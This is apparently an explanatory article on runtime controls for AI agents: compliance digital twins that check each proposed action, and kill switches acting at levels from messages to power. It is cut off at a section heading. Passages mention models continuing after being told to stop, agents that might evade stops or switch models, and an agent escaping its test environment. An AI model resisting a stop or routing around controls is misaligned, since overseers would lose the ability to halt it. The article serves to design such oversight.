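# Kill switches and compliance digital twins for autonomous AI agents

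## What a kill switch and a compliance twin are

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out through a tool, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use agents to answer customers, share files, write code and move money. Agents often act faster than a person can follow, so the people responsible for them want controls that work while the agent runs, without someone having to read every step.

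A compliance twin, short for compliance digital twin, is a separate, up-to-date software model of what an AI agent is allowed to do and of the environment it acts in. Every action the agent proposes must pass a check against this model before it takes effect. A kill switch halts a running agent, or removes its ability to act, without needing the agent's cooperation.

The phrase "kill switch" comes from machinery. The red button on a saw or a conveyor stops the machine as fast as possible, even if that damages it, and is simple enough for a frightened bystander to use. AI has no switch that simple. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Companies are instead experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the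 resources they run on.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. Its prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, contains the shop's instructions to refund customers whose parcels arrive late, but never more than they paid. A customer writes that a $60 kettle came ten days late. The model reads both the instructions and the message, then produces a tool call, a structured request for an action, to look up the order. Software runs the lookup and returns the result as text. The model reads it and produces a second tool call to refund $60. Wu and Gong (2026) describe this loop formally in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. At each step, the model takes in the conversation so far and produces either a tool call or a plain reply.

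No money has moved yet when the refund call reaches the enforcement point, a component outside the model that tool calls must pass through and that can refuse them. There the call is checked against the compliance twin, which holds the world state, meaning the facts a rule depends on, such as who the customer is, what she paid, and whether the shop has already refunded her. The twin also holds invariants, which are conditions that must still be true after an action. One might be that total refunds on an order never exceed its price. The $60 refund satisfies this invariant, so the payment system sends the money, and the model receives a confirmation and writes to the customer.

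Now suppose the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The model's input doesn't show that the payment went out, so the model proposes the refund again. The second call looks exactly like the first, but the twin's record shows that $60 has already been paid. Another $60 would break the invariant, so the enforcement point refuses the call.

That outcome depends on the twin's facts being right. If the record of the first payment reaches the twin a minute late, the check lets the forbidden second refund through. This is called a missed violation. If the twin lists the kettle at $40, it blocks a refund the customer is owed, which is a false block. The twin may also be out of service. The enforcement point then either blocks every action (fails closed) or allows every action (fails open), and its designers must choose which in advance. Failing closed at a refund desk annoys some customers, but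 the choice is harder for an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation.

The kill switch is for cases where checking has not been enough. Suppose the payment records lag all afternoon and the refund agent has begun paying hundreds of customers twice. A person or an automatic alarm has to stop it. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists the usual means: revoking the agent's credentials, isolating it from the company's other systems, and pauses or hard stops. It places the switch in a separate control system outside the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot ignore or disable it. Revoking the refund agent's payment credential would be enough here, because any refund calls the model went on producing would not move money.

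A full halt is often more than the case needs. A graded response uses smaller steps, such as blocking a single action, narrowing the agent's permissions or pausing it. A halt also does not repair the damage already done. The doubled refunds stay paid, and some orders may be marked as refunded although no payment was made. Engineers say a stopped system is in a safe state if it does no further harm. A refund desk is more or less in a safe state once it stops, but a chemical reactor is not. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley (2026) warn in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* that abrupt halts can leave physical systems in undefined or unsafe states.

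People also use "kill switch" in senses that do not fit this definition. The German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026 that two American politicians wanted the Department of Homeland Security to have authority to order a company to shut down an AI model. That is a legal power, and the company would still need a technical way to comply. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for halting agents, calls a halt that acts only through material the agent reads an "external" kill switch. This suits a defender who does not operate the agent and has no other access to it. However, it works only if the agent responds to what it reads, whereas an ordinary kill switch is attractive because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

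### Model, shadow and twin

The term "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010. Early uses were in aerospace, where engineers wanted a simulation of each individual aircraft that aged along with it. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a twin as a virtual model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, takes in fresh data from it, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Information must flow in both directions between the twin and the system.

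Much of the literature sorts digital representations by those data flows, a scheme associated with Kritzinger and Karner (2018), *Digital Twin in manufacturing*. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates it with cars. A design drawing on a computer is a digital model, because no data passes automatically between it and any actual car. The dashboard display of speed and mileage is a digital shadow, because data flows automatically from the car to the display but not back. A digital twin adds the return flow, so a change in the digital object changes the car.

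The same three categories apply to the refund desk. A refund policy written as code is a model. A screen that shows refunds as they happen is a shadow. A representation is a twin if it takes in live records and its verdict determines whether the payment is sent. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, explicitly allows twins of business processes and other things without material form, so a refund desk can have one. The report also quotes an industry definition under which a twin stays synchronised "at a specified frequency and fidelity". That clause matters a good deal for a compliance twin, since the doubled refund got through because the synchronisation was a minute too slow.

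Writers use "twin" more loosely than the scheme does. Kritzinger and Karner found that publications describing true twins were scarce, while models and shadows were more common. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) keeps the word "twin" for what it acknowledges is a shadow, on the grounds that security concerns make it very unlikely that a twin would be allowed to control the computing facilities. Sources also disagree about what counts as a return flow. The National Academies accept one that passes through a human decision, and *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) counts recommendations as well as direct control. A compliance twin in the sense used here meets a strict definition, because its refusal stops the action.

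### An unsettled name

"Compliance twin" has no agreed meaning, and the project with the strongest claim to the name models a company's regulatory duties rather than an agent's actions. Stanford Law School's *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Regulatory Compliance* describes this project, a pilot called ComplianceTwin that was scheduled from November 2025 to May 2026 with five Finnish enterprises: Tieto, Vaisala, iLOQ, PwC Finland and a large manufacturer it does not name. The pilot turns statutes, standards and guidance into structured legal knowledge that records obligations, exceptions, scope and which rules take precedence. A company can then work out which duties apply to it, where it falls short and what evidence an auditor would want. The planned results were a technical and governance blueprint, a prototype twin and an evaluation report. The twin might supply rules to a separate system that checks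 an agent's tool calls.

Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, proposes a "Governance Twin", an idea he credits to a 2025 paper he wrote with Doten and Greis. It is a layer that runs alongside an AI system, observes its behaviour continuously, detects drift and gives people a way to intervene. Rohde argues that complex systems usually fail through many small shifts, each defensible alone, which a check for single violations detects too late. This is a fair objection to any compliance twin that judges each action in isolation. But Rohde says the Governance Twin does not command the AI system directly, and in the scheme above it is closer to a shadow with an alarm. The paper is conceptual and reports no working system.

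Other uses of the term are less closely related. KPMG sells a service called "Digital Twin Compliance", which checks whether a twin itself meets the rules. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the twin is the agent's interface to a factory. It supplies sensor readings and functions to call, but doesn't check the agent. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes a "compliance-aware" twin for warehouse logistics that weighed compliance against production goals, whereas a compliance twin for agents normally treats a rule as a limit that can't be broken to increase output.

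The closest published match is a manifesto by van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, written for an industry body with more than 200 members. In their design, the agent proposes an action, a digital twin checks it against current conditions and constraints, and only validated actions go ahead. The manifesto also requires an emergency stop. They say such twins already work in production, in settings including hospitals, power plants and mines, but they give no measurements, and the lead author works for a company in the field. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) sets out a similar plan for buildings, in which every proposed command must pass a check against physical laws, legal requirements and minimum standards of comfort. If a command is refused, the plant runs on a certified fallback schedule. The paper is a research agenda, and most of the plan has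 yet to be carried out.

Several systems do all or much of a compliance twin's job under other names. Wu and Gong's Sentinel tries each action out on a copy of an organisation's records before allowing it. C-Trace, described in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026), intercepts every tool call and rejects those that break selected European data-protection rules, such as those on consent and the right to erasure. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) puts a "runtime governance layer" between a robot's plans and its movements. Most of the evidence about compliance twins comes from systems like these, and how far a result carries over depends on how much live world state the system had.

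### Why instructions and access rights fall short

Putting rules in an agent's prompt does not enforce them, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. The instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but it cannot block the action if the model proposes it anyway. Testing the agent beforehand does not solve this problem, because the agent may take different steps each time it is given the same task, and the number of steps can range from a handful to thousands.

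Access rights do block actions, so an agent without permission to send email cannot send any. But an ordinary access rule, as Kaptein and colleagues formalize it, takes as input only the agent's identity and the type of action. It leaves out the details of the request, the agent's earlier steps and anything other agents have done. An agent that may read a customer database and send email can therefore leak the database, and no access rule can distinguish harmless from harmful uses of the two permissions. Nor would an access rule have stopped the second kettle refund, since the agent had permission to issue refunds and this one was wrong only because of what had happened before it.

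Sometimes the model never receives the fact that determines whether an action is allowed. In Wu and Gong's example, a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. The sheet is a headcount-planning document that the personnel department had left there temporarily, and only personnel staff and management may see it. The user acted in good faith, the assistant followed the instruction, and no label on the file showed the restriction. A more capable model would have had no more information. Such facts are scattered across identity systems, permission records and document stores, so putting them all into the prompt would be difficult, and the model could still disregard them.

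Requiring a person to approve each important action helps up to a point. Kaptein and colleagues object that a large number of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time may approve requests without scrutiny. They also insist that the agent must not control whether the check happens, since an agent that decides when to call the checker can skip it. The manifesto describes agents "querying" a twin, which leaves unclear whether the agent controls the check, but its requirement that only validated actions execute suggests that the agent does not.

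Even an enforced check covers only written rules and relies on up-to-date records. The case for a kill switch is that such a check can fail when nobody thought to write the relevant rule, a record is wrong, or an action bypasses the enforcement point.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish what a control guarantees, but only if its assumptions hold. Kaptein and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent operates inside the environment the checker governs, and they concede that an agent able to write and run its own code might operate outside it.

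Experiments put agents or test cases through a control and count the errors. They can compare methods on equal terms, but the results depend on the mix of cases. Wu and Gong's test has 120 cases in an invented organisation, half of them violations. They present it as a diagnostic suite, closer to software unit tests than to a sample of real office activity. Forbidden actions are presumably much rarer in a real office. If one action in a thousand were forbidden and a check wrongly refused 2% of the permitted ones, staff would see about twenty false blocks for every real violation. A test in which half the cases are violations does not show this burden.

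Factories and stock exchanges have used stop controls for far longer than anyone has run AI agents, and their record includes emergencies in which operators hesitated or pressed the wrong thing. That record doesn't show how well a stop control works on a system that chooses its own next step and may look for another way to finish the job.

Reports of incidents with deployed agents show that a given failure can happen outside the laboratory. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because companies learn of only some failures and publish fewer. Surveys cover more organisations, but they only record what people say. In a 2026 KPMG survey cited by Kaptein and colleagues, 75% of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. This is good evidence that companies want such controls, but it isn't evidence that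 the available ones work.

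## How a compliance twin checks an action before it runs

A rule for an agent may concern the order of its steps or the facts of the case. A list of the agent's steps so far is enough to apply "Confirm who the customer is before paying a refund", but applying "Never refund more than the customer paid" requires looking up the purchase. A compliance twin therefore needs to mirror both the agent's intended behaviour and the world state, though some systems mirror only one.

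### Intended behaviour as a state machine

The plainest model of intended behaviour is a state machine, which lists the states a case can be in and the actions allowed in each. Suppose the shop that sold the kettle now wants its agent to follow five steps for every refund:

| State of the case | Only call accepted | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| New | Confirm the customer's identity | Identified |
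| Identified | Look up the order | Order found |
| Order found | Check the amount against the price | Amount approved |
| Amount approved | Pay the refund | Paid |
| Paid | Notify the customer | Closed |

A customer writes in about a late parcel, and the model immediately proposes a $60 refund. The case is still in the "new" state, where the enforcement point accepts only an identity check. It therefore refuses the refund, leaves the state unchanged and returns a message naming the missing step. After the customer passes the identity check and the agent completes the next two steps, the enforcement point accepts the same refund call.

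Real workflows branch and repeat, so a practical state machine tracks only the events that a rule mentions. *MI9* (2025), a proposed governance framework for agents, gives each agent its own state machines and typically keeps each pattern under ten events, so the check takes little time and memory.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test case from a standard benchmark in which a customer, Sofia Li, asks to return a digital camera. The agent fetched her order and disclosed its details before confirming her identity, even though a second language model was checking its output against the shop's policy. The paper's system, Agent-C, blocks the lookup unless the agent has already found the customer's account by email and that account owns the order. Without the ownership condition, a customer could pass the identity check as themselves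 and then ask about someone else's order. A rule that looks purely procedural may therefore need some world state. In this case, Agent-C has to query the shop's records because a list of steps doesn't show who owns an order.

Agent-C also intervenes earlier than the enforcement point in the refund example, checking a tool call while the model is still generating it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one, up to a retry limit.

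Rules that require an action are harder to enforce than rules that forbid one. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adds each proposed call to the record of the run so far and tests the result against written rules before the call executes. This can block a forbidden call, but it can't make the agent take a required step. A rule such as "the customer must eventually hear the outcome" can't be broken until the run is over, because the agent might still send the message, so *AgentLTL* checks such rules on the finished run. In one of its settings, a refused call goes through if the agent sends it again unchanged, so the refusal there works more like a reminder than enforcement.

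### Scoring a finished run

Companies were comparing finished runs with a prescribed workflow well before they had agents. This technique, called conformance checking, is part of process mining, the analysis of business software's records of which activity happened, when, and in which case. In the leading method, as described in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm pairs as many recorded steps as it can with prescribed ones without changing their order, and the result is called an alignment. Under the default scoring in *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020), a matched pair has a penalty of 0 and each unmatched step, on either side, has a penalty of 1.

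Suppose the refund agent looked up the order, checked the amount, paid the refund, issued a voucher that the workflow doesn't mention, and notified the customer. Four steps pair off. The skipped identity check costs 1 and the added voucher costs 1, for a total of 2. In the worst case nothing would pair off, and the five recorded steps and five prescribed steps would cost 10 between them. The fit is 1 minus the actual cost divided by the worst-case cost:

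1 − 2/10 = 0.8

This number is a poor measure of how serious a run's faults are. An agent that takes all five steps but confirms the customer's identity only after paying also gets 0.8, because the alignment counts the late check once as missing and once as added. An agent that looks up the order twice and never notifies the customer gets the same score for a much smaller fault. Elkoussy and Perez weight the rules differently in their own score, so a serious breach can count more than a trivial one. That helps rank finished runs, but an enforcement point has to allow or block the next action, and it should not let an agent skip the identity check because its average is good.

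The score also doesn't work halfway through a run. After two correct steps, aligning the run with the full workflow counts the three remaining steps as missing. Three deviations out of a worst case of seven give a fit of 0.57, although the agent has done nothing wrong. A live check therefore has to compare the run with the beginnings of permitted runs. Rehse and colleagues add that conformance checking is still not widely used, partly because many methods need a lot of computation and a process model that the company may not have.

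A run with a perfect fit can still be wrong, since the agent may check the amount at the right moment but get it wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) notes that binding an agent's actions to a process model can make skipped steps and missing approvals impossible, but doesn't guarantee that the agent's individual judgements are correct. The checker needs the facts of the case to catch a wrong amount.

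### World state as a graph

Sentinel, which Wu and Gong published in April 2026, is the most detailed example of a check against world state. It stores an organisation's records as a graph, in which labelled links join contacts, documents, projects and groups. A link may record that a person belongs to a group, or that data flows from a document to a person.

Each item also has properties that the agent doesn't see. A contact is active or inactive and has a scope, which in increasing order of restriction is external, team, internal or restricted. A document also has a scope, along with a sensitivity level from public to critical and sometimes an intended audience, such as personnel staff only.

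Sentinel tests every outgoing action against seven invariants. Four of them are hard, which means that breaking one blocks the action:

- The recipient must be active, so the agent can't write to a lawyer whose engagement has ended.
- Content from a conversation that began in an internal setting must not go to someone outside it.
- Data may flow from a document to a person only if the document's audience label or scope permits it.
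- If an email contains a dollar amount or percentage from a confidential document, Sentinel treats the email as carrying data from that document and applies the previous rule.

The other three are soft. They flag a recipient who shares a name with a member of the current project, a recipient whose scope is too low for the project, and the deletion of an important email thread.

Each invariant either holds, fails, or is indeterminate because the graph lacks a fact needed to check it. Sentinel returns "allow" if all the invariants hold and "block" if a hard one fails. If a soft invariant fails or a result is indeterminate, Sentinel returns "clarify", and the user has to settle the matter before the action can go ahead.

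Wu and Gong's definition sends a missing fact to "clarify", but their published pseudocode collects only invariants that have failed. Read literally, the pseudocode would allow an action when a fact is missing and nothing else is wrong, unless the code behind each invariant reports a missing fact as a failure. Anyone building such a system should decide deliberately whether a missing fact stops the action (failing closed) or lets it proceed (failing open).

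### The quarterly report

Wu and Gong describe a case in which a user asks an agent to read a partner overview and an internal report on third-quarter finances, then email a combined summary to Tom Lee, a contact at an outside company. Sentinel allows both reads because they don't send data anywhere, but it adds each document to a list of the session's sources. The email is the first action that could do harm, and Sentinel puts it through five phases.

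1. Translate. Sentinel turns the email into proposed changes to the graph. There are two, a link showing data flowing from the overview to Tom and another showing data flowing from the financial report to Tom.
2. Fork. It makes a speculative copy of the graph. The copy is really a thin overlay that stores only the changes, so the original stays untouched and a large organisation takes no longer to copy than a small one.
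3. Mutate. It adds the two links to the overlay.
4. Check. It tests the invariants on the result. The link from the overview passes, because that document's audience label permits partners. The link from the report fails, because the report's scope is internal and Tom's is external.
5. Decide. The failed invariant is a hard one, so Sentinel blocks the email and gives an explanation that names the report and the recipient.

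Neither read was a violation, and emailing Tom would have been fine if the agent had read only the overview, but emailing him after both reads is a violation. Wu and Gong report that the whole check takes less than a millisecond on a graph of about 100 items, whereas the model needs roughly one to ten seconds to produce its next step.

Sentinel links every document the agent has read in the session to every later recipient, without checking whether the message contains anything from those documents. Under the same rules, it would also block an email that only asked Tom when he was free for lunch. False blocks of this kind should become more common in longer sessions, as the agent reads more documents. Sentinel can also miss leaks. Its match on dollar amounts and percentages works only if the figures appear verbatim, and it checks tool calls but not the model's plain replies to the user.

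Sentinel records the immediate result an action would have and inspects it. Wu and Gong call this simulation, though it doesn't predict what anyone will do next. It is usually enough for deciding who may receive which document. Sentinel classified 93% of test runs correctly when given every relevant fact, and the proof that it makes no errors also assumes complete facts, along with correct invariants.

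### A general definition

The state machine looks at the agent's path and Sentinel looks mainly at the organisation's records. Kaptein and colleagues, in the March 2026 paper subtitled "Policies on Paths", give a definition broad enough for both. A policy is a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class. P is the path, the list of steps the agent has completed. s* is the proposed action, and Σ is a state the checker maintains across all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. In the kettle example, A is the refund agent, P lists confirming the customer's identity and finding the order, s* is a payment of $60, and Σ might record that another agent has already dealt with the complaint.

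Most of the example policies return only 0 or 1. One of them returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no human approval. A policy on data leaving the company returns a graded score instead. If the most sensitive material the agent has touched is at level 3 out of a maximum of 5, any attempt to send data outside scores 3/5, or 0.6. Other policies need Σ. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisory and trading sides from sharing information, but one agent's path doesn't show what another agent read before passing on a result.

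The checker then combines the separate policies into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Depending on the organisation's thresholds, the checker allows the action, pauses the run to add a hint or ask a person, or blocks the action and ends the task.

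This formula is correct only if the policies are independent, but in practice several may respond to the same sensitive document. It can also block actions too readily when there are many policies. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, which could stop an action that none of them would have stopped alone. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and recommend running new policies in a record-only mode before letting them block anything.

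The paper requires a policy to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same output. An auditor can then reproduce a decision from the stored inputs. The output can still be a probability, because it expresses uncertainty about the action, not randomness in the check. But nobody yet has enough labelled runs to show that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a violation seven times in ten. In the implementation the paper describes, the scores are severity ratings. That implementation is a product of Kyvvu, a company where two of the paper's three authors work, and the paper reports no experiments.

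The definition is useful mainly for working out what information a rule requires. It also shows how much a checker may depend on unchecked assumptions. Σ is a small record of tags and counters about what agents have touched, and the policy on outgoing data works only if someone has already labelled the data by sensitivity. Sentinel's graph is meant to store those labels.

### Written rules, a second model or past behaviour

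The definition does not specify what computes the function. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, October 2025) describes a control platform for agents that includes three kinds of checker. The paper presents a prototype but no experiments, so it illustrates the options without showing how well they work.

Compliance twins most commonly check actions against written rules. In AAGATE, a language model translates laws and company policies into Rego, a programming language for policies. A written rule always gives the same result for the same input, and an auditor can read it. But if the model mistranslates a law or policy, the checker will still apply the resulting rule.

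A written rule also needs structured inputs, which language models do not naturally produce. Kahani and colleagues describe the main contribution of C-Trace, their data-protection checker, as the component that converts free-form messages and tool arguments into events labelled with a category of data and a purpose. Checking whether the customer consented to that purpose is then simple, but a wrong label will consistently lead to a wrong verdict. Labelling therefore requires some of the judgement that written rules were supposed to remove.

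The second option is to check the action with another language model. AAGATE pairs each high-risk agent with a shadow monitor called Janus, which runs a different model in a separate container. Janus re-evaluates the agent's planned actions and raises an alert if they depart from what the agent should be doing. If the alert is critical, another component cuts the agent's network access. A language model can detect odd behavior that no rule describes, such as a polite email that gives away a negotiating position.

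Elkoussy and Perez object that reviewer models make errors that vary from run to run. Kaptein and colleagues exclude these models from their definition of a policy for the same reason. They would count the reviewer's opinion as one more step in the path that a deterministic policy takes into account. Wu and Gong's argument about missing facts also applies. If the agent couldn't tell that the "Team Reference Sheet" was confidential, a second model reading the same conversation can't tell either. Using a different model makes shared mistakes less likely, but text that misleads one model may mislead another.

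It is also unclear whether an action has to wait for Janus's evaluation or Janus only raises an alert while the action proceeds. Huang and colleagues say the evaluation takes place before execution. But every external action in AAGATE goes through a gateway, which they describe as checking allow-lists and rate limits and then executing the call, and they don't mention it waiting for Janus. If it doesn't wait, a fast action could finish before the alert arrives.

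The third option is to learn a model of normal behaviour from past runs. AAGATE's profiler builds a behavioural fingerprint for each agent using a Markov chain, which records how often each action follows another, and an isolation forest, which picks out cases that are easy to separate from the rest. Together they produce an anomaly score without anyone having to write down what the agent is supposed to do.

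Such a model learns what usually happens, which may not be what the rules permit. Suppose employees skipped the identity check on a third of last year's refunds because the queue was long. A model trained on those records will treat the skipped check as normal and won't flag an agent that skips it. But it will flag a permitted refund to a gift card if no customer has asked for one before.

The same choice arises in process mining. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) notes that the reference model may be made by hand or discovered from event logs. According to *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020), analysts usually check against a model that experts have designed to show how the process should run. An expert-designed model is the safer basis for compliance, since a model discovered from logs reproduces whatever was wrong with them. If the profiler also keeps updating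 while an agent's behaviour slowly shifts, each small departure becomes part of what counts as normal. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley warn that continuously learning systems can erode safety margins in this way unless the architecture protects the limits.

The three kinds of checker can work together, but they shouldn't have equal authority. Written rules belong at the enforcement point because only they give refusals that someone can later reproduce and explain. A second model or a learned profile is better suited to sending unusual actions to a person or prompting someone to write a missing rule.

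### Twins of physical plant

A twin has to predict the result of an action in a factory or warehouse, because the result depends on what people and machines do over the following minutes. In an office, the result is often clear as soon as the software has recorded the action.

*A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, the 2023 warehouse study, describes an early design of this kind. Fifteen mobile robots carried goods while nine workers took items off the racks. Robots travelled at up to one metre per second and had to slow to half that speed when a person, another robot or an obstacle came within a set distance. To choose that distance, the twin simulated the warehouse from its current state with several candidate values and scored each for safety and productivity. It then sent the preferred value to the robots.

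The safety score depended on how far each worker was from the nearest approaching robot. A worker scored 1 at four metres or more and 0.5 at two metres, and the warehouse got the lowest score among its workers. Productivity depended on how long orders took.

At first, orders arrived every 50 seconds, and a slowing distance of 5 metres worked well enough. When orders began arriving every 15 seconds, the same setting made them pile up, and workers were close to robots more often. For an operator who put safety first, the best distance was 3 metres in the quiet period and 4.5 metres in the busy one. It would be hard to predict that the quiet period needed the shorter distance, which is the argument for simulating from live conditions. However, the study took place entirely in software.

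Unlike Sentinel, this twin tests changes to a rule and does not check each movement a robot makes. It also weighs safety against output, so an operator who put productivity first would get a slowing distance of one metre in both periods. The study's model of the safety requirements includes a separate emergency stop, which an international standard for driverless trucks requires, and the twin adjusts only the extra margin on top of it. This division is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the adjustable margin for the legal minimum.

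*The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026), the technical version of the 2026 manifesto from the Digital Twin Consortium's working group, takes a stricter line. It sets out ten "laws" for agents in industrial plants. The shorter version left open whether an agent could decline to consult the twin, and the fourth law rules this out. Agents may observe, plan and make requests, but they must have no direct route to a valve, motor or switch. To run a reactor hotter, an agent must submit a plan for validation, and the control system carries out only what passes.

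Under the first law, validation must be deterministic even though the agent's reasoning is not. The system must be able to capture the plant's state at the moment of a decision and replay it later, so that investigators get the same verdict from the same conditions. The second law requires the validator to check plans against equipment limits and physical principles such as the conservation of energy. A plan that violates any of these must fail outright rather than be treated as a small deviation to correct over time. For emergencies that need a response in under a second, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley would keep conventional control and shutdown equipment, because agents built on language models are not meant to react that quickly.

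Van Schalkwyk, the lead author, has a commercial interest in these requirements. He founded and runs XMPro, which sells a platform for industrial agents, and he chaired the working group that developed the manifesto, according to the company's press release, EIN Presswire's *Digital Twin Consortium Publishes Industrial AI Agent Manifesto, Led by XMPro* (2026). The manifesto's technical version includes a checklist for evaluating vendors, so he led the writing of criteria that customers might use to choose between his company and its competitors. The manifesto's central idea doesn't depend on his authority, since Wu and Gong also conclude that enforcement should be separate from the model's reasoning.

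The manifesto's promise that safety is "structurally guaranteed" should be treated with more caution. If engineers build the plant as the fourth law requires, an agent cannot open a valve without passing the check. But the check compares the plan with a model of the reactor, and separating the components cannot guarantee that the model correctly predicts how hot the reactor will get.

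## How a kill switch stops a running agent

A compliance twin can approve a harmful action because a rule is missing or a record is wrong, and then someone has to halt the agent. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that conventional software carries out a model's tool calls, so revoking that software's credential or cutting its connection stops it, regardless of what the model outputs next.

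An agent also depends on machines, networks and electricity, so there are many places to stop it. These places often belong to different organisations. Perez argues that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system.

### Where a stop can act

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) map these places for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their "intervention levels" range from chips and buildings to the software and communications an AI system uses to act. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have technical control of the switch and may not be the company that made the AI. Interventions at a single level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip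 or the whole building.

The table applies this way of thinking to a company's agent that uses a model run by an outside provider.

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | What it stops | What may keep running | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Anyone who can write to the agent | The current task, if the model complies | Everything, if it doesn't | Very little |
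| Process running the loop | The company running the agent | New model requests and tool calls from that process | Remote sub-agents, queued jobs, calls already sent | Half-finished local work |
| Enforcement point | The company's security or platform team | New tool calls that pass through it | The model's output, and any calls that bypass the check | Other agents, if the block is broad |
| Credentials | Whoever issues them | New requests to services that check them | Jobs already accepted, tokens that services don't recheck | Anything else using the same credential |
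| Network | The company's network team or internet provider | Traffic over the blocked connection | Local actions, work already accepted elsewhere | Other software on that connection |
| Model provider | The provider, or whoever runs the gateway to it | New output from that model | Scripts already started, loops that can switch to another model | Other work on the same account |
| Chips | The cloud company or data centre | Computation on those chips | Copies elsewhere, jobs at outside services | Other customers' work |
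| Power | The data centre or electricity supplier | Every machine on that supply | Copies elsewhere, jobs at outside services | Everything else on that supply |

A message telling an agent to stop works only if the agent cooperates, so it is not a kill switch in the strict sense. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) set out to compare two ways of delivering the message, in the conversation and in the output of a tool. In experiments, some models have carried on despite being told to stop. Perez also cites the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A message is useful for asking an agent to finish tidily, as long as something else can stop the agent if it doesn't.

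Ending the process is more dependable, but the "stop" commands in agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build the loop, vary a good deal. *Airlock* (2026) compares several. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and iterations. OpenAI's Agents SDK can cancel a run at once or after the current turn, but it does not interrupt synchronous tools, which hold up the program until they finish. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep working on it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver may ignore a cancellation and "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

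A stop at the enforcement point can be both quick and narrow. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a product from their company, Aurite AI, that checks the kill switch every time an agent asks to act, so a stop takes effect on the agent's next action even if its credential has minutes left before it expires. The check delays every request, so it has to be fast, and they note that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking credentials. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

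Revoking credentials fully works only if there is a complete record of who holds them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those passed to sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts to do part of its task. Someone must set up this chain of credentials before an emergency. If the company has instead given its refund agent and its accounting software the same password, revoking that password stops both.

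Chip-level kill switches are mostly meant for much larger dangers than a faulty refund agent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists them, along with limits on the links between chips, among the controls that could restrict what a data centre computes. Axios reports a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would not run without a valid licence. The think tank says that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against attempts to get round them, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Chip-level switches are unsuitable for an ordinary business agent because the chips running its model may be serving many other customers, and turning them off would not recall a payment that a bank has already accepted.

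Choosing a level therefore requires knowing something about the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where it originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a person misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once.

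### A kill switch on the market

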